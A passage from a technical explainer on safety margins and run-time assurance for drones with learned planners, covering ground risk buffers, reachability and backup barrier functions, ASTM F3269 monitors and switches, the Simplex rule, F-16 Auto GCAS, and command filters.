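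SORA allows this, but the operator has to use the highest population density anywhere in the operational volume and the buffer, which may put the operation in a stricter risk class. Alternatively, the operator could fly the drone more slowly. At 3 metres per second, the slowest speed that EASA considers realistic for a multirotor, the two zones together shrink to 22.5 metres. The drone could then fly up to 17.5 metres from the line, and the buffer would end at the edge of the road. However, the inspection would take more than twice as long.

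The buffer depends as much on how the flight ends as on speed. In EASA's example, a fixed-wing aircraft flying at 30 metres per second needs a buffer of almost 3 kilometres if it only switches off its motor, because it can glide 20 metres for every metre it descends. If it also sets its control surfaces so that it can't glide, it needs only 151 metres. A parachute softens the impact but lets the wind carry the drone. Suppose the inspection drone has a parachute that opens in 1 second and lowers it at 5 metres per second. In a wind of 8 metres per second, the buffer grows from 32.8 metres to 136.

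Operators therefore have to set the buffer for a particular aircraft and emergency procedure. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area* likewise asks applicants to base the buffer on their aircraft's flight characteristics and explain how they calculated it.

### Sets that a system can stay in

Stopping distance works well for a drone flying straight at a fence. It is less useful for an aircraft that must turn away from one obstacle without hitting another, or that loses height while it turns. For these cases, engineers need a more general way to describe the states from which recovery is still possible.

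*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test of such a method on an F-16, begins with two definitions. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is control invariant if at least one controller can make it forward invariant using only forces that the machine can produce.

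The permitted area of the drone is not control invariant, because no controller can keep the drone inside when it is 20 metres from the edge at 15 metres per second. A smaller set is control invariant. Let d be the distance to the edge, v the speed towards it and b the available braking, and ignore delay and errors for the moment. The smaller set contains every state in which

d − v² / (2b) ≥ 0

While the drone brakes fully, d falls at the rate v. The braking distance v² / (2b) also falls at the rate v, because its rate of change is v/b times the rate of change of speed, which is −b. The two changes cancel, so the left-hand side stays constant. If it was not negative when braking began, it never becomes negative, and the drone stops inside the area.

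This smaller set is the recoverable set for a drone that recovers by braking.

### Computing the largest possible set

The braking formula describes the control-invariant set for one simple movement. In principle, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest such set, also called the viability kernel, for any vehicle model.

The method starts with a function h(x) that is positive when the state x is within the limits and negative when it is outside. For the drone, h can simply be the distance to the edge. The method then assigns to each state the best result that any sequence of commands could achieve, where the result of a flight is the lowest value that h reaches along the way:

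V(x) = the largest value, over all possible commands, of the smallest future h

For the drone 20 metres from the edge at 15 metres per second, V is 20 − 28.1 = −8.1, so even with perfect control it will end up 8.1 metres outside. At 40 metres and the same speed, V is 11.9. The drone can still stay inside if and only if V ≥ 0.

For most vehicles, nobody can write V as a formula, so a computer calculates it on a grid of states. It starts by setting V equal to h at every grid point, then goes through the points repeatedly. At each point, it tries the available commands, looks up V at the state each one leads to a moment later, and keeps the highest value. If that value is lower than h at the point, it becomes the new V there. The first pass identifies states one time step from an unavoidable breach, and later passes identify states further back from the limit, eventually including those several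 seconds away. To include wind, the computer assumes that the worst permitted gust opposes each command.

This takes so much computation because the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, a model with two variables, such as distance and speed, needs 10,000 points. Six variables, for position and velocity in three dimensions, need a trillion. A common quadrotor model also includes the drone's orientation and how fast it rotates, which brings it to twelve variables and 10²⁴ points. At four bytes per point, the table would fill four trillion terabytes. Singletary and colleagues report that methods for solving the underlying equation have become more efficient, but that this "curse of dimensionality" still makes them impractical for high-dimensional systems.

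An engineer can still use the method on a simplified model, such as one that treats the drone as a point with limited acceleration. The result is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the real drone can do everything the point can. A real quadrotor needs time to tilt before it can brake, so the engineer has to allow for that delay in the margin.

### Simulating one recovery

The backup-set method avoids the grid by asking less. It does not search for the best possible response to every state. The engineer chooses one recovery manoeuvre in advance, and the drone's computer simulates it from the current state, over and over, during flight. The current state counts as safe if the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits for T seconds and ends in a set already known to be safe. Singletary and colleagues write this as

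h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

| Symbol | Meaning | For the drone near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| x | Current state | Distance and speed |
| h | Positive within the limits, negative outside | Distance d to the edge |
| φ_b(θ, x) | Simulated state after θ seconds of recovery from x | Distance and speed after θ seconds of braking |
| T | Length of the simulation | 5 s |
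| h_b | Zero or positive inside the final safe set, negative outside | The smaller of d − v²/8 and 1 − v |
| h_I | Zero or positive if the current state counts as safe | The smaller of the two results |

The second part of the formula takes its value from the worst moment of the simulated recovery, so it is negative if the drone would cross the edge at any point. The first part uses only the last moment, and checks that the drone ends in the final safe set. In this example, the set contains the states in which the drone is moving towards the edge at no more than 1 metre per second and still has enough room to stop. The formula takes the smaller of the two values, so a state has to pass both tests. The formula mixes units, so only the sign of h_I has a clear meaning here.

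| Start | Simulated time T | Smallest distance to the edge | h_b at the end | h_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m away, 15 m/s | 5 s | 11.9 m | 1 | 1 (safe) |
| 20 m away, 15 m/s | 5 s | −8.1 m | −8.1 | −8.1 (unsafe) |
| 40 m away, 15 m/s | 3 s | 13 m | −2 | −2 (counts as unsafe) |

In the last row, the drone would stop safely, but the simulation ends after 3 seconds, when the drone is still moving at 3 metres per second and has not reached the final safe set. The method therefore rejects the state. A simulation that is too short makes the envelope smaller than necessary, but not unsafe.

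The final safe set has to be forward invariant under the recovery controller, and somebody has to prove this before the flight. This is usually much easier than proving it for the whole envelope, because the set can be small. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests using a region around an equilibrium, such as a steady hover, where a simple feedback law pulls the system back towards the centre. A "control barrier function", a term found in many titles on this subject, is a function like h_I that a command filter keeps from falling below zero.

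### Why the simulation is enough

The method relies on a theorem that the set of states with h_I ≥ 0 is control invariant and that the recovery controller keeps the system inside it. A simulation of a few seconds can therefore guarantee safety for all time.

If the current state passes the test and the drone then follows the recovery manoeuvre for one second, its new state will also pass. The new simulation covers the original manoeuvre from 1 second to T + 1 seconds, and the original simulation has already checked everything up to T. At T, the drone is in the final safe set, which lies entirely within the limits. The recovery controller keeps the drone in that set, so it is still there at T + 1 and has stayed within the limits throughout.

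The same argument works for any length of time, so the drone can follow the recovery manoeuvre indefinitely without breaking a limit or failing the test. The set is therefore forward invariant under the recovery controller. It is also control invariant, because the definition requires only one suitable controller.

The proof assumes that the real drone moves exactly as the simulated one does, and that the recovery uses no more force than the motors can produce. It also assumes that the computer checks every moment of the manoeuvre, but a computer can only check at separate times. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that a set defined by such checks is a relaxation of the true one, so it can include unsafe states. At 15 metres per second with a check every 0.5 seconds, the simulated drone moves 7.5 metres between checks and could pass through a pylon undetected. The engineer can cover these gaps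 by increasing the required distance from obstacles, because that distance can't change faster than the drone moves. At the same speed with a check every 0.1 seconds, the drone is never more than 0.75 metres from a checked point, so an extra 0.75 metres is enough.

The more important drawback is that the method counts a state as unsafe whenever the chosen manoeuvre fails, even if another would work. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes backup behaviour as typically safe but conservative. How much space this wastes depends on the case. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, compared the method with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and with sum-of-squares programming, which uses polynomials to prove that a function can't become negative. They found that, with a good backup policy, the method comes close to the largest possible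 safe set in many practical problems. For the drone near a straight edge, full braking is the best possible response, so the method wastes no space if the simulation is long enough.

Researchers have also found ways to enlarge the set. *SafeSpace* combines the safe sets of several backup controllers. This is sound because a drone in any one of these sets has a manoeuvre that keeps it in that set. If a drone can either brake or climb, only one of the two needs to work. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) replaces the final safe set with a larger region from which the drone can reach that set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) stores recovery trajectories and uses them to expand the set while the system runs. All three reduce the loss of space, but they add software that engineers have to verify.

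### Wind, model error and delay

The real drone will not follow the simulation exactly, so engineers add an unknown disturbance to the model and assume only that it stays below a stated bound. One disturbance term can cover both gusts and errors in the assumed mass or motor power, because both make the drone's acceleration differ from the model's prediction.

Suppose wind and model error together can reduce the drone's braking deceleration by up to 0.5 metres per second squared, from 4 to 3.5. Its braking distance could then grow from 28.1 to 32.1 metres, so the margin must be 4 metres larger.

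For more complicated movements, *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) simulates the recovery without the disturbance and subtracts an allowance, ε, from h along the simulated path. If the real drone could be 4 metres from the simulated one, a simulated distance of 6 metres to the edge counts as only 2 metres. The final safe set needs a similar allowance.

The difficulty is to find an ε that is large enough to be true and small enough to be useful. A standard bound from the theory of differential equations is

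ε = (D / L) × (e^(L × t) − 1)

Here D is the rate at which the disturbance pushes the drone off its simulated path, L is the rate at which the drone's dynamics can amplify an existing error, and t is the time since the simulation began. If D is 0.5 metres per second and L is 0.5 per second, ε is 1.7 metres after 2 seconds, 11 metres after 5 seconds and 147 metres after 10. A longer simulation gives the recovery more time to finish, but beyond some point it adds more to the allowance ε than it gains in space.

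This bound is often much too pessimistic because it ignores the recovery controller's corrections, such as steering a drone back after a gust pushes it sideways. An engineer who can prove that the controller keeps errors small can use a smaller ε. Another option is to estimate the disturbance in flight, as in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*. The margin then has to cover only the possible error in the estimate.

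The start of the simulation must account for delay and position error. If up to 0.6 seconds can pass before the recovery begins, the computer should first simulate 0.6 seconds of the worst command the learned component could give, then the recovery. For the drone near the edge, this increased the figure from 40.1 metres to 50.6. If the position may be wrong by 3 metres, the test has to succeed from every position within 3 metres of the estimate. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) achieves this by tightening the safety conditions, which takes less computation than testing each position separately. It still needs a bound on the error, which is hard to obtain when a neural network estimates the position from camera images.

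### Worst cases and probabilities

All the margins so far assume the worst value of each input, which can take up a lot of space. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second over a square field with sides of 300 metres, where tailwinds can reach 5 metres per second. Suppose also that the operator has measured the wind and found that the tailwind exceeds 2 metres per second in only one of every 1,000 approaches to the edge. The table compares three margins, all with the original delay, braking and position error.

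| Tailwind allowed for | Margin | Share of the field left to use | What the margin guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 m | 54% | No crossing in still air |
| 2 m/s | 49.3 m | 45% | At most one crossing in 1,000 full-speed approaches |
| 5 m/s | 65 m | 32% | No crossing while every input stays within its bound |

An operator who accepts a small probability of crossing the limit gains about 40% more usable space than with the worst-case margin. Probabilities also allow a smaller margin when there are several independent errors. EASA's default errors of 3, 3 and 1 metres add up to 7 metres, but all three are unlikely to be at their largest in the same direction at once. If they are independent and normally distributed around zero, and each figure has the same probability of being exceeded, the combined error with that probability of being exceeded is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 metres.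 But independence is hard to show. Close to a tall building, for instance, the drone may lose the signal from some satellites just where the gusts are strongest.

A worst-case margin no longer guarantees safety once an input exceeds its assumed bound. A gust of 6 metres per second breaks the assumption behind the last row of the table, and the calculation doesn't show how likely such a gust is. An engineer can choose a bound so high that nothing will ever exceed it, but the resulting margin may take up the whole field.

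Swiss rules combine the two approaches. *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), guidance from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) that still uses the older SORA 2.0, sets two requirements for operations where an escaped drone could do more harm. The probability of leaving the operational volume must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure, however unlikely, may take the drone outside the ground risk buffer. This division seems sensible, because a low probability of leaving the operational volume is tolerable when the buffer is still in reserve, but no further margin protects people on the ground beyond the buffer.

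The margin for a tailwind of 2 metres per second would fall far short of the Swiss target. If the drone approaches the edge 20 times an hour, one crossing in 1,000 approaches could mean one every 50 hours, which is 200 times the rate the target allows. To meet the target, the drone could cross in at most one of 200,000 approaches. To show this with 95% confidence from flight tests alone, an operator would need about 600,000 approaches without a crossing, or 30,000 flight hours. The result would apply only to the conditions in which the drone was tested.

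Few operators have this much data. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a report by American universities for the Federal Aviation Administration, says that data on drone hazards and accidents are scarce. It recommends a risk assessment that needs little data and combines reachability with maps of what a drone might hit. It also finds that extreme wind shear and turbulence at low altitude in cities significantly reduce a drone's ability to manoeuvre. A gust there can therefore increase the stopping distance both by adding speed and by weakening the braking. If an operator can neither bound the wind with confidence nor measure how often it is strong, the safest remedy is to fly more slowly, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

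## The monitor, the switch and the recovery manoeuvre

A margin protects people only if some part of the drone acts on it in time. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) divides this work among four parts built around the learned component. It is the second edition of the 2017 drone standard. ASTM still listed it as active in March 2026, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, showed no later edition in June.

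### One control cycle

The inspection drone is 10.5 metres from the power line, and its learned planner commands it to fly towards the road at 8 metres per second. The drone is only permitted to fly within 30 metres of the line. ASTM would call the planner the "complex function", its term for anything that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance. A mass-produced car component or a human pilot could also be the complex function.

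The cycle begins with the input manager, which collects data for the other parts and rejects values that can't be right. It first checks range and format. For example, a compass heading has to lie between 0 and 360 degrees, but the 32-bit number that carries it can hold values in the billions. The input manager then checks whether the data are consistent. If the current in the power line pushes the compass reading from 90 to 140 degrees, the new heading is still in range, but the gyroscopes register no turn, so the input manager can mark the heading as unreliable.

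The safety monitor compares the cleaned data with the outer limit, 30 metres from the line, and the inner trigger threshold, where recovery has to begin. At 8 metres per second the drone needs a margin of 19.8 metres, so the threshold lies 10.2 metres from the line. The drone is 0.3 metres past the threshold, so the monitor selects a recovery function.

The switch then connects that recovery function to the flight controller. It takes instructions only from the monitor and passes on commands from exactly one source at a time, so a faulty planner cannot keep control. The recovery function brakes the drone. ASTM requires its output to be available when the switch selects it, and the simplest way to ensure this is to run the function continuously, even while the planner is in control.

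If the drone comes back inside the threshold, the monitor may return control to the planner. If it stays between the threshold and the limit, the recovery function keeps flying the drone. If the drone crosses the limit, ASTM counts this as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, whatever the planner did to cause it.

### Which parts need high assurance

The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function all need strong evidence that they work. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, engineers who worked on the standard's second edition, explain in *ASTM F3269* how strong that evidence must be. The engineer determines the level of assurance that the planner's job would normally require, and the parts that bound the planner must meet that level. If a planner error could kill someone and aviation practice would require level A, the strictest, all four parts must reach level A. Being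 a backup does not lower the requirement, because nothing else would prevent a bad command from causing the accident.

The recovery function may fly worse than the planner, but it has to work everywhere the planner operates. The flight controller and motors need comparable evidence that they work, since every recovery depends on them.

ASTM expresses the conditions in which the arrangement works as a formula:

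coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each M is the set of conditions in which one monitor detects trouble. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the conditions they share. The drone may operate only in conditions where at least one monitor and at least one recovery function are available.

The formula doesn't check that the recovery manoeuvre suits the problem the monitor detects. Over the road, for example, the formula counts the position as covered because the battery monitor works and hovering is possible, but hovering doesn't help when the battery is running out. Nagarajan and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the monitor must be able to trigger a *suitable* recovery function. Engineers should therefore check each monitor together with the manoeuvre it triggers.

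### The Simplex switching rule

A monitor checks the drone at intervals, perhaps ten times a second, and nothing restrains the learned component in between. Under the Simplex rule, the learned component therefore keeps control only if the drone will still be in a recoverable state at the next check.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* explains why this is enough. The monitor checks every state the system could reach if the unverified controller ran for one more interval and the trusted one then took over. If any of those states would break a limit, the monitor switches to the trusted controller. A system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the monitor always switches while recovery is still possible.

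Here is the rule applied to the faster drone, which flies at 15 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It is 35 metres from the edge, and a faulty planner is accelerating it towards the edge at 4 metres per second squared. Spare room is the distance that would be left between the drone and the edge after a full stop, counting only the 0.1-second delay between checks.

| Time | Distance to edge | Speed | Spare room now | Spare room at next check | Decision |
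|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 35.0 m | 15.0 m/s | 6.9 m | 3.8 m | Planner keeps control |
| 0.1 s | 33.5 m | 15.4 m/s | 3.8 m | 0.7 m | Planner keeps control |
| 0.2 s | 31.9 m | 15.8 m/s | 0.7 m | −2.5 m | Switch to braking |

A monitor that tested only the current state would let the planner continue at 0.2 seconds, because the drone could still stop in time. By the next check it would be too late, and the drone would stop 2.5 metres outside.

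The prediction in the table uses the command the planner has issued. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common alternative, which shrinks the recoverable set by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If this drone's top speed is 20 metres per second, its spare room can shrink by 40 metres per second, or 4 metres between checks. The monitor would then switch whenever less than 4 metres remained, which is one check earlier in this example. The drone loses some space, but the monitor can work without the planner's command.

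Both versions need a recoverable set that engineers have calculated and proved beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance by checking its behaviour during operation. With this method, neural networks prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the check, which has to finish on time. If it doesn't, such systems fall back on a stored safe sequence of commands, according to Jäger and colleagues.

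### Where the 0.6 seconds go

The margins for the faster drone assumed a delay of 0.6 seconds before braking. ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. One plausible division is:

| Stage | What takes the time | Delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Measuring the position and combining it with inertial data | 0.15 s | 2.25 m |
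| Monitoring | Waiting up to 0.1 s for the next check, then calculating for 0.05 s | 0.15 s | 2.25 m |
| Switching | Changing the source of commands | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Actuation | Tilting until the drone brakes fully | 0.25 s | 3.75 m |
| Total | | 0.6 s | 9 m |

The Simplex rule already looks ahead as far as the next check, so the engineer should not allow for the wait until that check a second time.

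Calculation need not take long. In a driving simulation, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* measured about 12 milliseconds per step for a Simplex monitor, in which time this drone would travel 18 centimetres. Infrequent checks cost far more:

| Time between checks | Total delay | Margin at constant speed | Margin if the planner accelerates towards the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
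| 0.1 s | 0.6 s | 40.1 m | 50.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 46.1 m | 65.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 53.6 m | 85.1 m |

At constant speed, the drone needs 15 metres more room for each extra second of delay. If the planner is accelerating the drone, checking once a second instead of ten times a second increases the room needed by 34.5 metres.

A single bad position reading can trigger a needless intervention, so engineers sometimes require three breaches in a row before the monitor acts. At ten checks a second, this adds a delay of 0.2 seconds. The margin must then grow by 3 metres at constant speed, or by about 7 metres if the planner is accelerating the drone. If engineers add this requirement without enlarging the margin, the monitor will make fewer needless interventions but miss more necessary ones.

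### Four ways to recover

No recovery manoeuvre is safe everywhere. The inspection drone, flying at 60 metres beside its road, has four to choose from:

| Manoeuvre | Suitable for | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hover | A bad command, with good position data and enough charge | The position estimate drifts. At 1 m/s, the drone moves 15 m during a 15-second hover and may hit the wires |
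| Return | A lost radio link or rising wind | The take-off point is on the other side of the line, and the direct route crosses the wires |
| Land | A nearly empty battery | The drone is over the road. The descent takes 20 s, long enough for a car to arrive |
| End the flight by stopping the motors | A drone that no longer responds to control | The drone is at the edge of its area, moving towards the road at 4 m/s. It falls for 3.5 s and lands on the road, 14 m further on |

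Unlike a parked car, a hovering drone uses energy continuously and depends on its motors and its position estimate. Hovering is therefore a temporary measure that allows time to choose another recovery manoeuvre.

The monitor must therefore be able to switch between recovery functions. ASTM requires this and a priority scheme for choosing among them, and suggests picking the one with the lowest-risk outcome. A recovery function should also notify the monitor when it can't complete its manoeuvre. The drone can't use a fixed order such as "hover, return, land, stop the motors", because landing is a good choice over a field but a bad one over the road. The ranking of limits from the hazard analysis is a better basis for the choice.

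Ending the flight is the crudest option, but it is sometimes the right one. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of low-flying cargo drones. If the aircraft breaches its geofence, the run-time assurance system terminates the flight to keep it from reaching a populated area. This is reasonable because the planned route crosses unpopulated land, where the main loss in a crash would be the aircraft and its cargo.

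A person can also be the last resort. In another example from the same paper, a light aircraft has an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If the autopilot misbehaves, an assured recovery function takes over, and the pilot can still disconnect the system or take the controls. A remote pilot is a weaker backup for a drone because the handover depends on the radio link, and at full speed the inspection drone travels 8 metres during EASA's default reaction time of one second.

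### Giving control back

After a recovery, the learned component may repeat the command that caused the trouble. For example, a planner that has mistaken the edge of the road for the power line may keep commanding 8 metres per second towards it. As the drone brakes, it needs less margin, and soon has enough room for the planner to regain control. The planner accelerates again, the monitor intervenes again, and the drone jerks towards the edge of its area. Engineers call this "chattering". ASTM advises designers to prevent it, and requires them to ensure that changing the source of commands doesn't cause harmful jolts. Switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable alone.

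*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum time under the trusted controller, called the dwell time. The main controller gets control back only if two conditions hold:

- the predicted next state is within the safe set
- t ≥ t_HA + T_d

Here t is the current time, t_HA is when the trusted controller took over and T_d is the dwell time, which gives the trusted controller time to stabilise the system. A second, stricter threshold for handback also helps. The inspection drone might switch to recovery 10 metres from the line but return control only once it is back within 5 metres.

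Neither remedy fixes a planner that is still wrong. With a dwell time of 5 seconds, the drone could repeat the same failed handback up to 12 times a minute until its battery ran low. The planner can keep running while disconnected, so the monitor can check its proposed commands before returning control to it. It is also sensible to cap the number of recoveries, so that after three in one minute, for instance, the drone lands or waits for the pilot.

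### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best operational evidence for this architecture comes from Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s away from the ground. ASTM uses it as a worked example, treating the pilot as the complex function. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

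The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and height, and compares that path with an onboard digital terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the recovery begins at the last moment and includes a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain.

The designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions (Shapiro, *Point of Recovery*). Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off. If it interrupted low flying and combat training, it would soon be off in most aircraft, where it could save nobody. The designers therefore accepted that it would miss some crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that it was designed to prevent up to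 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before.

To find out what pilots would consider a needless intervention, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort threshold. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the point where a pilot would no longer object to a recovery and the last point where the hardest possible pull-up would just clear the ground. If this were two seconds, the errors in position, map and timing could together use up no more than two seconds.

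The budget is in seconds because the same height above the ground leaves less time in a dive than in level flight. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The interviews don't measure how often the system intervenes needlessly in service, and neither Lyons and colleagues nor Lockheed Martin gives that rate.

In testing that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If those recoveries were independent and representative, the true failure rate would be below about one in 560 with 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, since the system entered service in late 2014. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*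 (2026) quoted the head of the company's Israeli branch giving those totals as minimums. The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so it has already exceeded the forecast for lives.

These are the manufacturer's figures, and they don't show how many aircraft crashed with the system switched on. Counting a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Lockheed Martin reports that in one case the student pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder. Even so, a pilot who is unconscious in a steep dive will almost certainly crash if nothing intervenes. Other operators have found the record persuasive. Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin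 to install it.

Earlier flight tests also showed the risk of handing control back to the pilot wrongly, even for a moment. Mark Skoog, an engineer from the programme quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, said that when pilots could always override the recovery, an override of 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. His team concluded that giving pilots total override would reduce the protection, though Lockheed Martin says that the system in service does have an override function.

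Engineers can't assume that the inspection drone would match this record, because mountains stay where the map shows them, whereas wires may be missing from the map and cars move. The order of priorities may also need to change, because no pilot on board will switch off an irritating monitor, and a missed intervention above a road can kill someone who never agreed to the risk. Engineers can therefore accept more needless stops, provided the stops are safe.

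### Failing together

The most serious objection to the architecture is that whatever misleads or disables the learned component may do the same to the monitor. Suppose the planner issues a dangerous command once in 100 flight hours and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the drone breaks a limit once in 100,000 hours. If 5% of the dangerous commands have a cause that also disables the monitor, the drone breaks a limit about once in 2,000 hours. Making the monitor ten times more reliable in the other 95% of cases would hardly change that figure.

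Separation works well against faults that spread through hardware and software. If the monitor runs in its own protected part of the chip, as in the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, it can keep running when the planner's software crashes. ASTM recommends such partitioning and allows several monitors with different methods and inputs. But it leaves hardware and software integration outside its scope and lets designers distribute the functions as they wish, so a manufacturer could draw four separate boxes in the design and run them all on one computer. Evidence that they can't fail together has to come from another part of the approval process.

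NASA's Langley Research Center took separation further with Safeguard, a device that a drone carries alongside its autopilot. Safeguard determines the drone's position independently of the autopilot and compares it with stored boundaries and limits on height and speed. As the drone nears a boundary, Safeguard first signals the autopilot to take avoiding action. If the drone continues, Safeguard can stop the motors early enough for the drone to fall inside the boundary. For the inspection drone at 60 metres and 8 metres per second, it would have to stop the motors at least 28 metres before the boundary, plus an allowance for delay and wind.

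The design keeps the part that engineers must verify small, and software errors in the autopilot cannot corrupt it. However, a jammer can block satellite signals to two separate receivers as easily as to one. NASA's designers therefore provided for a second source of position data, for operations where satellite navigation is not enough. Safeguard's final recovery is also the crudest of the four, so the boundaries it enforces need clear ground inside them.

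Running the monitor on a separate device does not protect against a wrong assumption. If the map shows the road 15 metres from its true position, a monitor with its own computer, battery and receiver will still enforce the wrong boundary. A separate monitor will also miss violations of any limit it does not check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* injected faults that made simulated cars skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of fuel budget. In 108 runs, a Simplex monitor that checked only for collisions and road position detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions with or without it. The two authors chose faults that such a monitor was bound to miss, so the result is little evidence of how common those faults are.

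The F-16 system works even though it shares the airframe, control surfaces and electrical supply with the pilot, because the pilot usually fails by losing consciousness or orientation, which does not affect the terrain map or the navigation system. Engineers can look for the same property in a drone by listing each sensor, power supply, map and assumption, and asking whether its failure would both cause a dangerous command and prevent the recovery. On the inspection drone, low sun blinds the planner's camera but not the laser scanner, so it would not prevent the recovery. But the drone has a single battery, and a sudden loss of power would stop the planner, the monitor and the motors at once. A second battery for the monitor would not keep the drone in the air, so the operator has to fit a parachute with its own power supply or keep people out of the area where the drone could fall.

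## Filters that correct unsafe commands

Suppose the inspection drone drifts slightly outwards while flying along the edge of its area. A switch replaces the planner's whole command and makes the drone brake to a hover, although a small sideways correction would have kept it inside and let the inspection continue. Singletary and colleagues argue that such interventions often sacrifice the task, and that fast machines increasingly need to operate at their limits.

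A command filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible and passes on safe commands unchanged. The planner therefore keeps flying the drone, even close to a limit.

### The nearest safe command

The filter needs a rule for how quickly the drone may approach a limit. Let h be a function that is zero or positive in the states the drone must stay in, and negative everywhere else. The usual rule is

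ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at 10 metres and α is 1 per second, at least 3.7 metres must remain after one second and 1.4 metres after two.

The function h is a control barrier function if the machine always has at least one command that satisfies this rule. The filter then looks for the command u that is closest to the planner's command u_p:

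minimise |u − u_p|², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance and the rule is linear in u. Computers solve such small problems quickly. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports an average solving time of 0.09 milliseconds and a maximum below 0.4 milliseconds, for a drone that receives a new command every 10 milliseconds. With a single limit, the filter doesn't need a solver and can use a formula given in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025).

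Take a drone flying straight at a fence. Its distance to the fence is d, its speed v is above zero, it can brake at a, and the command u is its acceleration towards the fence. A suitable h is again the room left after a full stop:

h = d − v² / (2a)

As the drone moves, d falls at the rate v, and the braking distance changes at the rate vu/a. So ḣ = −v − vu/a, and the rule becomes

u ≤ a (αh/v − 1)

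The values below are the highest permitted accelerations for a drone that flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Negative values mean the drone has to brake.

| Distance to fence | h | α = 0.5 per second | α = 1 per second | α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.5 m | −0.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
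| 15 m | 2.5 m | −3.5 m/s² | −3 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

With α = 1, the drone may still accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared when it is 30 metres from the fence, but at 20 metres it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or more. A switch with no margin would do nothing until 12.5 metres and then brake as hard as possible. A smaller α makes the filter start earlier and more gently, but the drone flies more slowly near the fence. For any α, the required braking never exceeds 4 metres per second squared while h is positive or zero, so the drone can always brake as hard as the filter requires.

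The filter also does not change the harmless parts of a command. At 20 metres and with α = 1, if the planner commands an acceleration of 3 towards the fence and 2 along it, the nearest safe command is −1 towards the fence and 2 along it.

These figures leave out delay and position error. At 10 metres per second, the earlier values of 0.6 seconds for delay and 3 metres for position error reduce the available stopping distance by 9 metres. The drone at 30 metres would then already have to brake, and the drone at 20 metres could no longer stop in time.

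### Mixing in the backup manoeuvre

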